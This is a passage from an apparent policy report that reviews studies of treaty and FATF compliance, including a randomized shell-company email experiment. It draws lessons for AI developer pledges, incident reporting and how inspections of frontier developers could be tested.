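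Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that intends to keep its promise may still be tempted to break it in a crisis, and having made the promise gives it a reason to try harder to keep it. Some of the improvement before signing may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments improved their policies because they planned to sign.

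They had a technical objection as well. When they switched off only the correction for selection in von Stein's model, the estimated effect in the first two years rose by only about four points. Most of the gap between the two results therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. They also argued that one of her variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable.

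For their own estimate, the researchers paired signatories with countries that had not signed. The two countries in each pair had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were similar in income, trade, democracy and openness to foreign capital. The researchers could match 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

| Comparison | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
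|---|---|
| All signatories and non-signatories, no adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons in 2000, adjusted for economic conditions | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein, adjusted for unmeasured reasons to sign | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched pairs | 24 points in the year after signing |

The last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43 points. Matching also can't rule out unmeasured differences between governments that signed and those that didn't. Still, both sides find that signing had some effect at first, and both accept that governments willing to comply were more likely to sign. The original 50-point gap shrinks by roughly half in Simmons's two estimates and by about three quarters or more in von Stein's.

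Article VIII could screen governments because the IMF usually wanted them to remove the restrictions before it accepted their signatures. AI pledges rarely have an entry test. A company could sign the Paris Call without showing anyone how it handles incidents, so other companies and governments learn little from its signature about whether to trust it. Membership would be more informative in a group that admitted developers only after an outside institute had checked their reporting procedures, even if joining changed nothing afterwards.

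### The FATF's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the best-measured case of soft law with a penalty attached. A group of mostly large, rich economies founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism. Nearly every country has promised to follow its recommendations, which require banks, among other things, to find out who really owns an account and report suspicious payments.

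Visiting experts review each country roughly every ten years, and the FATF uses their reports to decide which countries to name in public. Its "black" list is for the worst cases. The FATF asks governments to make their banks restrict business with two of the countries on it, Iran and North Korea. Its "grey" list is for countries that have serious gaps in their rules but have promised to fix them, and the FATF does not ask for such restrictions on them.

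Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors penalize countries listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) because they treat a listing as a sign of risk. They may lend less or demand more paperwork, and in her account the country's own banks then press the government to change the law. She found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF wanted, and that cross-border bank lending to them fell by about 14%.

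Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance questioned the market explanation, that banks lend less to listed countries, in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2021). They published a fuller analysis in 2024. Gaps in the economic data had reduced the original lending study from 47 listed countries to ten. When they included all 47, along with 88 countries that were never listed, the estimated fall in lending was less than 3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no general harm to foreign investment or World Bank aid.

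They think banks have better information than the lists provide. A bank already has to consult dozens of other lists, many of which conflict, and it can buy a risk profile of an individual client from a specialist company. A bank learns from a listing only that the client's country has weak rules.

In 2021, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF used different methods and found a large effect, estimating that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The size of the financial damage is therefore unsettled. The evidence that governments fear it is much stronger. Officials and business groups in the Philippines and Thailand pushed for reform to avoid a listing, and other countries hire consultants to prepare for their reviews.

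A penalty can thus change laws even if it seldom does much damage, as long as finance ministers expect it to. That expectation could fade if enough listed countries saw no harm. A government that fears the penalty also has more reason to pass the law that reviewers will read than to make banks and company agents obey it.

### Emails from false customers

Under the FATF's standards, firms that set up companies for others should find out who the real owner is. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman tested whether firms obeyed by trying to buy anonymous shell companies, which the standards forbid. These companies have no real business and no traceable owner, but they can hold bank accounts and own property, so criminals use them to hide money.

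*Global Shell Games* describes an experiment in which researchers posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for confidential companies. Some of the invented customers looked harmless, while others had the profile of a corrupt official or someone financing terrorism. A firm counted as compliant if it asked for certified proof of identity, and as partially compliant if it asked for an ordinary copy of a passport.

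*Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, analysed how 1,639 firms in 176 countries responded to differently worded requests. Some requests mentioned the international rules, some mentioned penalties, and some appealed to proper behaviour. A comparison group received a plain request. Because the firms were assigned to these groups at random, the comparison avoids the unmeasured differences that complicate the studies of treaties.

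Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Mentioning the rules or penalties did not make firms more careful, and offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less careful. Customers with an obvious link to terrorism got fewer replies, but some firms were still willing to help them.

Surprisingly, firms in the rich countries that had written the standards followed them least. To get one offer of an untraceable company, a customer had to approach about eight firms in rich countries, about 12 in developing countries and about 25 in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands. In the United States, only ten of the 1,722 firms contacted asked for certified documents.

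This may be a result of who had faced pressure, since a shortage of money or trained staff can't easily explain it. Rich countries had threatened tax havens with blacklists for years, and the havens had introduced licences and inspections for the firms that set up companies. American states competed for the same business and mostly didn't ask who owned a company. The FATF had rated the United States non-compliant on this point in 2006, but nobody could punish it.

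This explanation is plausible but less certain than the results on wording. The researchers could randomise emails but not countries, so firms in tax havens may have been more careful for other reasons, such as having richer clients who expected paperwork. Many firms also never answered, which could mean that they were politely refusing or that a spam filter had caught the email.

The failure of the message about penalties is weak evidence about the effect of real penalties, because a customer who mentions that the law is strict while asking for help to get around it doesn't make an inspection more likely. The FDA's letters about missing trial results mostly worked, but they came from a body that could fine the recipients.

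### Criticism from abroad

Soft law often relies on embarrassment, so it matters whether the public cares. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested this in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022), using the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which countries set their own emissions targets and face no formal penalty for missing them.

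In survey experiments, national samples of Americans received different descriptions of a country's record and of how other countries had reacted, then gave their opinions. Foreign criticism increased support for complying. It had more influence when the country had kept part of its promise than when it had done everything or nothing. A government could weaken the effect of the criticism by defending its record. Democrats responded more than Republicans. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

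Survey answers are weak evidence that policy would change, especially on a subject that few people vote on. The researchers also told respondents what the country had done, whereas with AI the public would first have to learn that a company had withheld a model from testers or kept quiet about an incident. If the public did find out, criticism may work best on developers that already do some testing and claim to be responsible, and least on those that have promised nothing.

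### Agreement and conflict with the case histories

Penalties are associated with better results in the statistical studies, as the contrast between the case histories of reporting on bank accounts and on biological research also suggested. The success of trade and finance treaties also fits the history of chemical testing, in which laboratories and companies profit from following the rules.

The studies agree less about openness. Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from transparency clauses, yet scores in ICAO's audits of aviation regulators rose over the decade to 2024 as the results were published more widely. Both findings can be right, because published audits helped the United States and the EU decide whose airlines to restrict, while information published under a human rights treaty is seldom used by anyone with that much power. The clinical trials are harder to reconcile, because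 reporting rose considerably without any fines.

The evidence on capacity also conflicts. The missing reports on ozone and biological research fit the managerial school's emphasis on staff and money, but the shell company experiment points the other way. This may be because the tasks differ. Filling in a long government return takes several ministries, while asking a customer for a certified passport takes one sentence in an email. A small country could easily fail to file an incident report because it lacks capacity, but a frontier developer has the staff and money to write one.

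### Too few developers for ordinary statistics

The IMF dispute involved up to 133 countries and the shell company experiment involved thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, most of them in two countries. An institute might inspect six of 12 developers, chosen at random, and find that five of the six then reported their incidents properly, compared with two of the other six. That difference would be large, but even if inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to them about 12% of the time. If the companies had volunteered for inspection, the selection effect would make the comparison even weaker.

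AI also changes too fast for the usual methods. Simmons could draw on 31 years of data, and the FATF's reviews are about a decade apart. A developer may replace its best model within months. A new law, a frightening incident or a White House request can also alter every company's behaviour at once. The effect of a pledge is then very difficult to separate from everything else that happened that year.

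Compliance is also harder to measure when conduct is hidden. The shell company researchers could observe it because firms had to reply to their customers, whereas an AI developer can conceal an incident without having to reply to anyone. The public count of incidents can also rise either because companies have become more honest or because their models have become more dangerous.

Researchers could still copy the email experiment in parts of the AI market with many sellers, such as firms that rent out computing power or offer access to models. A research team could pose as customers with more or less suspicious plans and see which firms check who they are. The team could also report the same kind of harmless flaw to many companies, tell a randomly chosen group of them that a government institute would receive a copy, and compare how quickly the two groups replied.

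Because there are so few frontier developers, an institute would need to compare each company with itself repeatedly. Each month, it could tell a randomly chosen half of the developers that inspectors would check their internal logs for that month. Later it could examine the logs for all the months to see whether companies had reported a larger share of their incidents when they expected a check. Two years with 12 companies would produce 288 monthly observations, though these would be less informative than data from 288 separate companies. The developers would first have to let the inspectors see the logs.
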